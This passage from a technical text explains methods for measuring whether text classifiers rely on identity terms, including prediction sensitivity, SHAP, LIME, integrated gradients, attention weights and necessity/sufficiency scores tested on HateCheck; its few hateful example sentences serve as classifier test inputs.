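Krishna and colleagues also tested whether $P$ matches people's judgments of which predictions are biased. They trained one classifier on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labelled with 28 occupations, and another on toxicity data from Jigsaw. From each test set they took 900 texts the classifier had misclassified. At least three crowdworkers saw each text with the classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was biased with respect to gender, and the majority decided. For example, labelling a woman who "practices dentistry" a nurse counts as biased.

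The workers agreed only moderately. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the biographies and 0.47 for the comments. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the majority judgement.

| Measure | Bias in Bios | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| $P$, all features weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Word substitution | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| $P$, gendered word list | 0.340 | 0.227 |
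| $P$, gendered word list × embeddings | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| $P$, status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| $P$, status model × embeddings | 0.441 | 0.374 |

In the rows marked "× embeddings", Krishna and colleagues also multiplied the weights by the embedding values. These values can be negative, so the new weights don't fit the definition of $P$ unless someone makes them positive and rescales them. Without that step, the Lipschitz bound doesn't cover this variant, which did best.

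The best variant clearly beat word substitution, but the study doesn't show that derivatives are better than substitution in general. The substitution baseline swapped only words from a list of gendered terms. When $P$ also used a word list, its lead was 0.014 on biographies and 0.013 on comments. Most of the improvement came from weighting a wider set of words and from the embedding values. A fairer comparison would use the status model to choose which words to replace or delete, but Krishna and colleagues didn't try this.

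In the top row, all features have equal weights, so $P$ contains no information about gender, yet it still correlates with judgements of gender bias. Presumably some texts make the classifier sensitive to everything, and its errors on those texts look biased more often. The same effect may explain part of the correlation for the other versions of $P$.

The choice of texts also limits the conclusions. Krishna and colleagues used only misclassified texts because they expected to find more bias there, and the workers judged about half of the predictions biased. The results therefore show how well the measure separates errors that look biased from other errors, but not how it behaves on correct predictions, which can also depend on gender. For example, the study would have excluded a nurse's biography that the classifier labeled correctly only because it says "she". The correlations also don't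 show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use, where biased predictions are probably much rarer than in this sample.

It is also unclear what the workers were judging, because they saw one text and one prediction and couldn't know what the classifier would have predicted for a man. One example in their instructions was a woman with 25 years of experience in data analytics whom the classifier called a nurse. This may well be a stereotype, but only a test on the classifier could establish that her gender caused the error. A status model trained to detect stereotypically female words might agree with the workers partly because both respond to stereotypes.

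The results depended on the quality of the status model. When Krishna and colleagues removed half of the texts about women from its training data, the correlation on biographies fell from 0.441 to 0.259, below that of word substitution. With a status model trained on the other dataset, the correlation was 0.365 for biographies and 0.238 for comments. They recommend using a word list if no accurate status model is available.

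### Comparing one model with another

Krishna and colleagues find the absolute value of $P$ hard to interpret and recommend using $P$ only to compare two models with the same input features and labels. This conflicts with Maughan and Near's warning that sensitivities from different models aren't comparable, and a small change to the toy classifier supports the warning. If $g$ is 10 instead of 1 when a text contains "gay", and its weight is 0.3 instead of 3, every text gets the same score as before, but the derivative for "Some people are gay" falls from 0.590 to 0.059.

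The same rescaling is possible in neural networks that learn their own embeddings. One network's embeddings can be ten times as long as another's, with smaller weights in the next layer to compensate. The two networks then give the same output for every text but differ tenfold in $P$. Comparing $P$ between networks is safer if both use the same fixed embeddings. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature also removes the discrepancy in the toy example, since $10 \times 0.059$ and $1 \times 0.590$ are equal.

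Wang and colleagues' experiments from 2025 point the same way. Within a single model, the size of the gradient on identity terms was a good predictor of which outputs would change under substitution. Each word has hundreds of derivatives, one per embedding value, so they had to be condensed into one number. Averaging them with their signs worked considerably worse than taking their length (the square root of the sum of squares). If a word had just two derivatives, 0.4 and −0.4, they would cancel to give an average of 0, but their length would be 0.57.

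Ranking different models was less successful. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with versions trained or prompted to be less biased, and used the average explanation score on identity terms to predict which models' outputs would change least when those terms were substituted. Gradient length ranked the BERT models well for race and religion, but no method they tried was consistently as good as running the substitution test itself on 200 to 500 validation texts. They advise against choosing models this way, especially because computing the explanations often takes longer than the substitution test.

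## Feature attributions on identity words

Feature attribution methods give each word in a text a number for its contribution to the score. Developers first used them for debugging. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a popular one, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A substitution test would not have found this because it covers only the words on a list, while attributions cover every word in the text.

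To measure dependence on a protected attribute, researchers add up the attributions on identity terms. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $I(x)$ is the set of identity terms in the text, the reliance score is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i \in I(x)} \phi_i(x)$$

The result depends heavily on the method used to compute $\phi_i$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities, as attributions for the toy classifier's score of 0.982 on "I hate gay people" show.

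### Removing a word or fading it in

Occlusion blanks out one word and scores the text again:

$$\phi_i^{\text{occ}}(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. "I hate people" scores 0.731, so the attribution of "gay" is 0.251. This is a single finite difference. With a real network, the blank may be a deletion, a special mask token or an embedding of zeros, and the choice can change the result.

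Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i^{\text{g×i}}(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the toy classifier, the feature for "gay" is 1, so multiplying it by its derivative gives the derivative itself, 0.053. With embeddings, one multiplies each of the word's embedding values by its derivative and adds the products. The result is what occlusion would give if the score changed linearly between the text and the blank. The toy classifier's 0.053 is far too small because its score has saturated.

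Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the text:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For text, they suggest a baseline in which all embeddings are zero. The equivalent for the toy classifier is a text with no words, which scores 0.119. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, "hate" and "gay" fade in together and the log-odds rise as $-2 + 6\alpha$, so

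$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{gay}} = \int_0^1 3f(1-f)\,d\alpha = \frac{3}{6}\,(0.982 - 0.119) = 0.431$$

Software approximates the integral by computing derivatives at 20 to 300 points on the line.

"Hate" also gets 0.431, and together the two words account for the whole difference of 0.863 between the text and the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, which is called completeness. Occlusion doesn't, and here it gives each word only 0.251, leaving 0.361 unassigned, because when either word is removed, the other keeps the score high.

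### Averaging over partial texts

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to classifiers under the name SHAP. Imagine starting from a blank text and adding the words back one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that word arrives:

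$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of the text's $d$ words and $v(S)$ is the score of a text containing only the words in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ are added before word $i$ when the words are added in a random order.

Since "I" and "people" have no weight, only the order of "hate" and "gay" matters. If "gay" is added first, it raises the score by 0.612, from 0.119 to 0.731. If "gay" is added after "hate", it raises the score by 0.251, from 0.731 to 0.982. The average of the two increases is 0.431. Occlusion is the special case in which the word is always added last.

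Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline, missing words get zero, and a word's attribution never falls when the model changes in a way that raises or preserves that word's effect in every partial text. The theorem doesn't determine $v$, the function that assigns a score to each partial text, so the evaluator still has to decide what it means for a word to be missing. Exact computation requires scoring all $2^d$ partial texts for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above about 20 features. In practice, software scores a random sample of them.

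LIME scores partial texts too, but fits a straight-line model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what its default version computes. LIME draws a random number of words to delete, deletes that many at random, scores what remains, and by default repeats this 5,000 times. It then fits

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

by weighted least squares, where $z_i$ is 1 if the partial text contains word $i$ and 0 otherwise. Partial texts with fewer deletions get more weight, and $\beta_i$ is the attribution. With equal weights and a long text, $\beta_i$ is roughly proportional to the average score of the partial texts that contain word $i$, minus the typical average for the other words.

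Given enough samples, the attribution for "gay" in "I hate gay people" is 0.381 with the default weights and 0.461 with equal weights. "People" gets about 0.03 even though it doesn't affect the classifier's score, because a straight line can't fit the curved score and part of the error is attributed to irrelevant words. Changing the setting that controls the weights can even reverse the sign of an attribution. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, "came" has a negative attribution when the setting is about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the setting.

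Lundberg and Lee found weights that turn this regression into a calculation of Shapley values. A partial text with $k$ of the $d$ words gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

For a four-word text, the weight is 0.25 for each partial text with one or three words and 0.125 for each with two. The blank text and the full text get infinite weight, so the fitted line must match the classifier's scores on both. With these weights, "gay" gets an attribution of 0.431 and "people" gets exactly 0.

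### Correct answers to different questions

| Method | What it computes | "gay" in "I hate gay people" | "gay" in "Some people are gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Derivative at the text, times the feature's value | 0.053 | 0.590 |
| Occlusion | One finite difference | 0.251 | 0.612 |
| LIME, default weights | Slope of a line fitted to many partial texts | 0.381 | 0.612 |
| Shapley value | Average of differences over partial texts | 0.431 | 0.612 |
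| Integrated gradients | Average derivative between baseline and text | 0.431 | 0.612 |

In "Some people are gay", only one word has any weight, so every method except the plain derivative assigns that word the whole difference between the sentence's score and the blank text's score. The methods give different results for "I hate gay people" because two words raise the score and their effects overlap.

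All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.053 is how steeply the score would begin to fall if "gay" counted slightly less. The 0.251 is how much the score would fall if the writer deleted "gay" and kept "hate". The 0.431 is the word's share of the rise from 0.119 to 0.982 when two words that play identical roles get equal credit. The occlusion figure, 0.251, shows whether deleting "gay" would keep the comment from being removed. The score would still be 0.731, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the comment anyway. Dividing the whole score among the words requires a figure like 0.431, since occlusion doesn't account for all of it.

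When applied to log-odds, all five methods assign "gay" exactly 3 in both sentences, because the toy classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of its features. This makes log-odds a sensible choice for simple models. In a neural network, how a word affects the log-odds usually depends on the neighbouring words, so the methods can disagree on log-odds too.

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always match either. For "Muslim families met at the mosque", "Muslim" has a Shapley value of 0.421 and an integrated gradients attribution of 0.408. The difference is larger in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output is the smaller of two inputs and the baseline is zero for both. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input that equals 1, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either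 answer "somewhat subjective".

### Choosing the baseline

Most of the measures in earlier sections are feature attributions, either with a particular baseline or with none. Prediction sensitivity has no baseline and, as Krishna and colleagues point out, is a form of feature attribution specialised to the protected attribute. When the feature is 1, it equals the absolute value of gradient times input.

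Substitution is occlusion with another group's word in place of the blank. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the same text with identity terms $a$ and $b$, and let $x_\varnothing$ be the text with a blank there. Then

$$f(x_a) - f(x_b) = \big[f(x_a) - f(x_\varnothing)\big] - \big[f(x_b) - f(x_\varnothing)\big]$$

The score difference after a swap is therefore the difference between the two words' occlusion attributions in the same context. In "I hate … people", the attributions are 0.251 for "gay", 0.222 for "Muslim" and 0 for "straight". Swapping "gay" for "straight" changes the score by 0.251, but swapping "gay" for "Muslim" changes the score by only 0.029. A classifier that treats all identity terms as equally toxic would have large reliance scores but a counterfactual gap of zero. Fryer and colleagues suspected that Perspective treated mentions of religion this way.

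Integrated gradients and Shapley values also become substitution tests if the baseline is a counterfactual text. When the two texts differ in one word, completeness forces the entire score difference onto that word. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the original word and its replacement, with $j$ running over the embedding values, then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_j (e_j - e'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

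This is the exact link between derivatives and swaps. The effect of a swap depends on the average slope along the line between the two words, while prediction sensitivity uses the slope at one end. In the earlier example with log-odds $x_p - x_p^2$, the two measures disagree because the score rises along the first half of the line and falls back along the second.

If the counterfactual text changes several words, these methods also divide the score difference among those words. Changing "Muslim" and "mosque" to "Christian" and "church" lowers the toy classifier's score by 0.612. The Shapley method attributes 0.421 of this to "Muslim" and 0.190 to "mosque" (rounded), while integrated gradients attributes 0.408 to "Muslim" and 0.204 to "mosque".

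An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much a reliance score can depend on the baseline. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which could describe a classifier that gives a text a score of 1 only if it contains both an insult ($x_1$) and an identity term ($x_2$). Each word gets an attribution of 0.5 relative to a blank text. If the baseline instead keeps the insult and lacks only the identity term, the identity term gets 1 and the insult gets 0. The classifier and text are the same in both cases, so a reliance score is hard to interpret if the baseline isn't reported with it.

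### Splitting a group disparity into words

Completeness also connects attributions on single texts to differences between groups. Let $\Phi_w(x)$ be the total attribution on all occurrences of word $w$ in text $x$, or 0 if the word doesn't occur. If the baseline score $f_0$ is the same for every text, then

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_w \Phi_w(x)$$

Taking the average for each group and subtracting cancels $f_0$:

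$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0] = \sum_w \Big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi_w \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_w \mid A=0]\Big)$$

The disparity in average score is therefore a sum with one term per word. This holds for any classifier, but not every attribution method works. Occlusion attributions don't add up to the score, and a baseline of counterfactual texts has a different score for each text. Even a blank baseline can leave an extra term, the difference between the groups' average baseline scores, if a network gives different scores to blanks of different lengths.

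*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) credits Lundberg (2020) with applying Shapley values to statistical parity in this way. Here is an invented example with the toy classifier, using log-odds so that each attribution is the word's weight.

| Word | Weight | Comments about Muslims that contain it | Comments about Christians that contain it | Contribution to disparity |
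|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 2 | 60% | 0% | 1.2 |
| mosque | 1 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| hate | 3 | 20% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | 1.9 |

Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" everywhere would remove 1.2 of the 1.9. The decomposition also shows the 0.4 from "mosque", although nobody had listed that word. A person still has to recognise that "mosque" is a proxy and that a toxicity classifier should use "hate".

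The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests the decomposition on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. In the simulation, lenders under-report women's defaults, so the training labels are biased. This has no visible effect on the model at first, because none of its four features is correlated with sex. When the tutorial adds a feature that is correlated with sex, a score for buying a certain brand, the model predicts different risks for women and men, and the decomposition traces the difference to that score. The tutorial then adds an error in women's job histories that shifts the predictions in the opposite direction. The overall disparity disappears, but the decomposition still shows two large contributions with opposite signs.

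Finally, the tutorial added a column for sex to the model's inputs. The brand score's entire contribution moved to that column, while job history's contribution did not change, so the brand score had evidently been a proxy for sex. Conversely, if a developer hides the identity terms from a text classifier and retrains it on biased labels, some of the disparity may move from "Muslim" to a proxy such as "mosque".

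The decomposition doesn't show why a word is more common in one group's texts. In the loan simulation, women's reported incomes could be lower because of reporting errors or because women really earned less, and the SHAP tutorial acknowledges that the results would look the same in either case. The 0.3 from "hate" is ambiguous too, since comments about Muslims may be abusive more often, or the people who collected the dataset may have searched for abuse. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that dividing a disparity among features ignores causal relations between them. For example, "Muslim" and "mosque" get separate rows even though a writer may mention a mosque only because the comment is about Muslims.

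### Attributions and demographic parity

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, treat demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible Shapley value for the protected attribute. To illustrate this, they trained a stand-in for the COMPAS model, which they couldn't access, and found a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.05 for race, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the race column. The shuffled column is a useful control because it shows how large an attribution can be when the feature carries no information.

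However, the equivalence fails in both directions. A model that uses only proxies for race gives race a Shapley value of zero but can still produce unequal average scores. Conversely, suppose the insurer from the red car example predicts accidents from $X - A$, car colour minus race. Race contributes −1 to the difference between the groups and car colour contributes +1, so demographic parity holds exactly even though the attribution on race is large. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) argues that demographic parity may indicate fairness even when a model treats groups differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* therefore measures unequal treatment from Shapley values instead of predictions.

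Whether an unused feature gets zero also depends on how $v$ handles missing features. Suppose half of all comments contain both "Muslim" and "mosque" and the other half contain neither, and a classifier adds 1 to the log-odds for "mosque" and ignores "Muslim". A comment with both words has log-odds 0.5 above average. If $v$ fills in each missing word independently, "mosque" gets 0.5 and "Muslim" gets 0. If $v$ is the expected output *given* the words already present, each gets 0.25, because the presence of either word implies the other. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but offer independence as a simplifying assumption for computing them. The independent version measures functional dependence, while the conditional version mixes in statistical dependence and so can give an identity term a positive reliance score in a classifier that never uses it.

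### Early uses in training

Researchers soon began to use attributions for changing toxicity and hate speech models as well as examining them. Liu and Avci (2019) trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty on the integrated gradients of identity terms. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) did much the same for hate speech classifiers based on BERT, using a form of occlusion that averages over different surrounding words. In both cases the training loss had roughly the form

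$$J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I(x)} \phi_i(x)^2$$

Penalising attributions on identity terms pushes the effect of every term towards that of the baseline. Logit pairing pushes the terms' effects towards each other, so a classifier can satisfy it by treating them all as toxic. The attribution penalty prevents this, but the classifier will still tend to miss comments that are hateful only because of the group they name.

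The penalty also covers only the listed words. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* gives the example "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran". A model trained not to rely on "Muslim" still labels this sentence hate speech and places strong emphasis on "quran".

### Attention weights

The emphasis in that example is an attention weight. BERT and similar networks repeatedly update the representation of each word with a weighted average over all the words in the text. The weight that word $i$ places on word $j$ is

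$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{E})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{E})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $E$ that the network computes from the two words. The weights from each word add up to 1. They are attractive as attributions because the network computes them anyway.

To detect proxies, *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* trains a second network to predict the protected group, much like the status models of Krishna and colleagues. It adds up the attention on each word over all layers and parts of the network, takes the top $k$% of words in each network, and measures how far the two sets overlap. The final measure summarises the overlap over many values of $k$. (As printed, the formula adds up the attention that each word *places* on others. That would give every word the same total, so the intended sum is presumably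 over the attention it receives.)

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. The weights have no sign, so a large weight on "Muslim" doesn't show whether the word raised the score, lowered it or did neither. The network also multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the word, and if that vector has no effect on the output, neither does the weight. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Jain and Wallace questioned the link between attention weights and outputs in 2019, while Wiegreffe and Pinter maintained that the weights remain useful. Sarpong and Commey write that the main objection is that quite different weights can produce almost the same prediction, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as one plausible explanation but not the only one.

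*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* mathematically compares attention weights with gradients and LIME on an attention-based text classifier, and concludes that gradients and LIME give more insight than the weights alone. A large attention weight on an identity term is a good reason to test that term, but it doesn't measure the term's effect on the classifier's output.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

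Attribution methods can also favour some words or positions for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested six methods on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on three such datasets and recorded which token got the highest attribution. An unbiased method would give each position the highest attribution equally often. The table shows the distance from that even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum).

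| Method | BERT, three datasets | ModernBERT, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39, 0.53, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.66, 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15, 0.11, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six cases, and in one example it strongly favoured the start of the text. The newer model, ModernBERT, had weaker position preferences than BERT on two of the datasets and about the same on the third, but its attributions favoured particular tokens more than BERT's did on all three.

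Some of these preferences may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. If the output of a network trained on random labels happens to depend on the first token, an attribution that highlights that token is correct. Kamp and colleagues reply that different methods gave different results on the same network, so the network can't be the only source. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being biased.

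Another test used real language, with classifiers that detected causal statements almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, presented in all six possible orders so that the strongest clue appeared equally often in each position. BERT's attributions were still skewed slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. Integrated gradients on ModernBERT sometimes highlighted punctuation and words like "the".

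Kamp and colleagues didn't test identity terms, but position bias in an attribution method could distort reliance scores. If one group's terms tend to come early in sentences and another's come late, a method that gives early words more attribution will make the classifier look more reliant on the first group's terms. Moving a term to different positions would help reveal this. Another check is to replace the term with a neutral word, such as "local" for "Muslim" in "Muslim families", and see how much attribution the neutral word gets.

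## Whether an identity word is necessary or sufficient for the prediction

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give each word a necessity score and a sufficiency score. A word is *necessary* to the extent that changing it would change the prediction, and *sufficient* to the extent that keeping it would preserve the prediction when other words change. An attribution on an identity term doesn't show whether the term is necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

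Their example is "I hate women". Hate speech, as they use the term, has to target a protected group, so "I hate oranges" doesn't count. A good classifier therefore needs the word "women" to flag the sentence, but it shouldn't flag a text just for containing "women".

A single importance score can fail to show whether an identity word is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. For example, one classifier might flag a text only if it contains both "hate" and "women", while another flags any text that contains either word.

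| Classifier | "I hate women" | "I hate oranges" | "I love women" | Shapley value of "women" in "I hate women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | flagged | not flagged | not flagged | 0.5 |
| Needs either word | flagged | flagged | flagged | 0.5 |

The first classifier gets all three sentences right and the second gets two wrong, but the Shapley value is the same for both. "Women" is necessary but not sufficient for the first classifier's prediction, and sufficient but not necessary for the second's.

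A large reliance score on a hateful text is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make the same distinction for features in general in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Some features, such as punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, such as negation words, are necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label, so even an ideal model has to use them. Identity terms are necessary but not sufficient in hate speech detection, whereas "she" is irrelevant when a classifier guesses someone's occupation.

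### Definitions under intervention

Let $f(x) = y$ be the classifier's decision on text $x$ (here "hateful"), $y'$ the opposite decision, $a$ the word in position $i$, and $a'$ some replacement. An intervention, written $c_{i\leftarrow a'}$, puts $a'$ in position $i$ of a text $c$ and leaves the other words alone. The necessity of the word is

$$N = P_{c\sim \mathcal{D}_n(x)}\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

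and its sufficiency is

$$S = P_{c\sim \mathcal{D}_s(x)}\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_n(x)$ and $\mathcal{D}_s(x)$ are distributions over texts similar to $x$. Necessity starts from similar texts that contain the word and that the classifier flags, and asks how often replacing the word removes the flag. Sufficiency starts from similar texts that lack the word and that the classifier doesn't flag, and asks how often inserting it produces one.

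Balkır and colleagues took these definitions from work on tabular data, where it is usually clear how to change a feature. In text, a word like "women" has no opposite value to switch to.

### Masking and refilling

Sampling similar texts separately for every word would take too long, so Balkır and colleagues change several words at once and use each altered text for several scores:

1. Mask a random subset of the words. For necessity, the subset includes the word of interest. For sufficiency, it leaves that word out.
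2. Fill the gaps with a language model, which can put between one and seven tokens in each. Neighbouring masked words form a single gap.
3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. Take a weighted average of the results.

If $k_s$ of the text's $n$ words are masked in sample $s$, the weight is $1/k_s$ for necessity and $1/(n-k_s)$ for sufficiency. When the classifier doesn't flag neutral text, the estimates amount to

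$$\hat N_i = \frac{\sum_{s} \frac{1}{k_s}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_s)\neq y]}{\sum_{s} \frac{1}{k_s}}, \qquad \hat S_i = \frac{\sum_{s} \frac{1}{n-k_s}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x_s)= y]}{\sum_{s} \frac{1}{n-k_s}}$$

where the first sums run over samples that mask word $i$ and the second over samples that keep it. The weights share out the credit. If four words change together and the flag disappears, each gets a quarter of the credit, and if only one original word remains and the classifier still flags the text, that word gets all of it. To save computation, the estimates also drop the explicit conditions on $f(c)$.

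Sharing credit can give a word a score above zero even when replacing that word alone wouldn't change the prediction. In the toy classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, replacing "gay" alone never removes the flag from "I hate gay people". But if all subsets are equally likely and the fillers have no weight, the estimated necessity of "gay" is 0.38, because some samples mask "hate" as well. Even "people", which doesn't affect the classifier's output, gets a necessity of 0.16 and a sufficiency of 0.57. Something similar seems to happen with real classifiers. For one of Balkır and colleagues' models, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1 in "These Muslims disgust me so much", but "so" and "much" still had sufficiencies of 0.30 and 0.37. It therefore helps to compare a word's score with the other words' scores rather than with zero.

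### Why the filler model learns only from neutral text

The filler is a version of GPT-2 that Balkır and colleagues trained further on 130,430 harmless texts from Wikipedia discussions, Twitter, Reddit and news comments. They deliberately left out the hateful texts. Much of the text about Muslims in the full training data is hateful, so a filler trained on all of it would often write something hateful when completing a sentence around the word "Muslims". An accurate classifier would flag that sentence, and "Muslims" would look sufficient even though the classifier had reacted to the filler's words. When the filler's words are neutral, a flag is better evidence that the classifier reacted to "Muslims" itself.

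Deleting the words instead would leave broken sentences. BERT can fill the gaps too, but it guesses the original word about half the time, so predictable words would look unimportant just because BERT often restored them.

### HateCheck

The test sentences came from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short cases in 29 categories, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat or a misspelled insult. Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Eleven categories contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". They created most cases by filling templates with terms for seven protected groups, so each protected group appears in the same sentences. Five annotators checked each case and agreed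 almost perfectly.

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets: Founta and Davidson (both tweets) and Vidgen (Reddit posts). One classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse in general, which need not target a protected group. For each classifier, they computed necessity and sufficiency for "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences that it had correctly flagged. They then checked whether the scores matched the classifier's errors on other HateCheck sentences.

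### What high sufficiency predicts

If an identity term is sufficient, the classifier should also flag harmless sentences that contain it. The table compares sufficiency with the false alarm rate on neutral and positive sentences such as "I live with two Muslims".

| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | False alarms, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | False alarms, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
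| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The false alarm rate rises with sufficiency across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, except for one reversal between the two Vidgen classifiers on women.

This result is not very surprising, because computing sufficiency is nearly the same experiment as the false alarm test. Both put "Muslims" in sentences and count how many the classifier flags. Sufficiency surrounds the word with neutral machine-written text, while the false alarm test uses handwritten sentences that are neutral or positive. The result is still good evidence that the fillers work, and that sufficiency can stand in for a false alarm test when nobody has written one.

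### What low necessity predicts

If an identity term is not necessary, the classifier should flag abuse of any target. HateCheck tests this with abuse of individuals ("You make me sick"), unprotected groups such as artists, and objects such as cauliflower.

| Classifier | Necessity, "women" | Necessity, "Muslims" | Flags on individuals | Flags on unprotected groups | Flags on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
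| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 15% | 19% | 5% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 72% | 45% | 37% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 18% | 37% | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 28% | 26% | 14% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 61% | 40% | 0% |

The Founta abuse classifier has the lowest necessity for both words and the most flags in every column. Flagging insults to individuals is reasonable for a classifier of general abuse, but flagging 37% of complaints about objects is not. The Vidgen hate classifier has the highest necessity and the fewest flags.

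Between these extremes, necessity scores predict much less. The Davidson and Vidgen abuse classifiers have almost identical scores, but one flags 28% of the abuse of individuals and the other 61%. For "women", the Davidson hate classifier has a necessity score nearly as low as the Founta abuse classifier's, but it flags far less abuse of individuals and hardly any complaints about objects.

### Where average SHAP and LIME values miss the difference

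Balkır and colleagues also averaged ordinary attribution scores for the same words. The average SHAP score for "Muslims" was 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson abuse classifier, which suggests that they rely on the word about equally. But their false alarm rates are 78% and 22%. The word's sufficiency is 0.82 in the Founta classifier and 0.41 in the Davidson classifier, while its necessity is 0.65 and 0.83. This is a milder version of the difference between the "either word" and "both words" classifiers.

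LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier even though that classifier flags 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims. It gave "women" almost the same average in the Founta abuse classifier (0.011) and the Vidgen hate classifier (0.012), although their errors are nearly opposite. All of LIME's averages were close to zero, and most were smaller than their own standard deviations, so its default settings may be poorly suited to such short sentences.

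Across the twelve combinations, SHAP's rank correlation with the false alarm rate was 0.79, compared with 0.98 for sufficiency and 0.60 for LIME. A developer who ranked classifiers by SHAP would usually order them correctly, but would get some badly wrong.

### Effects of the replacement text

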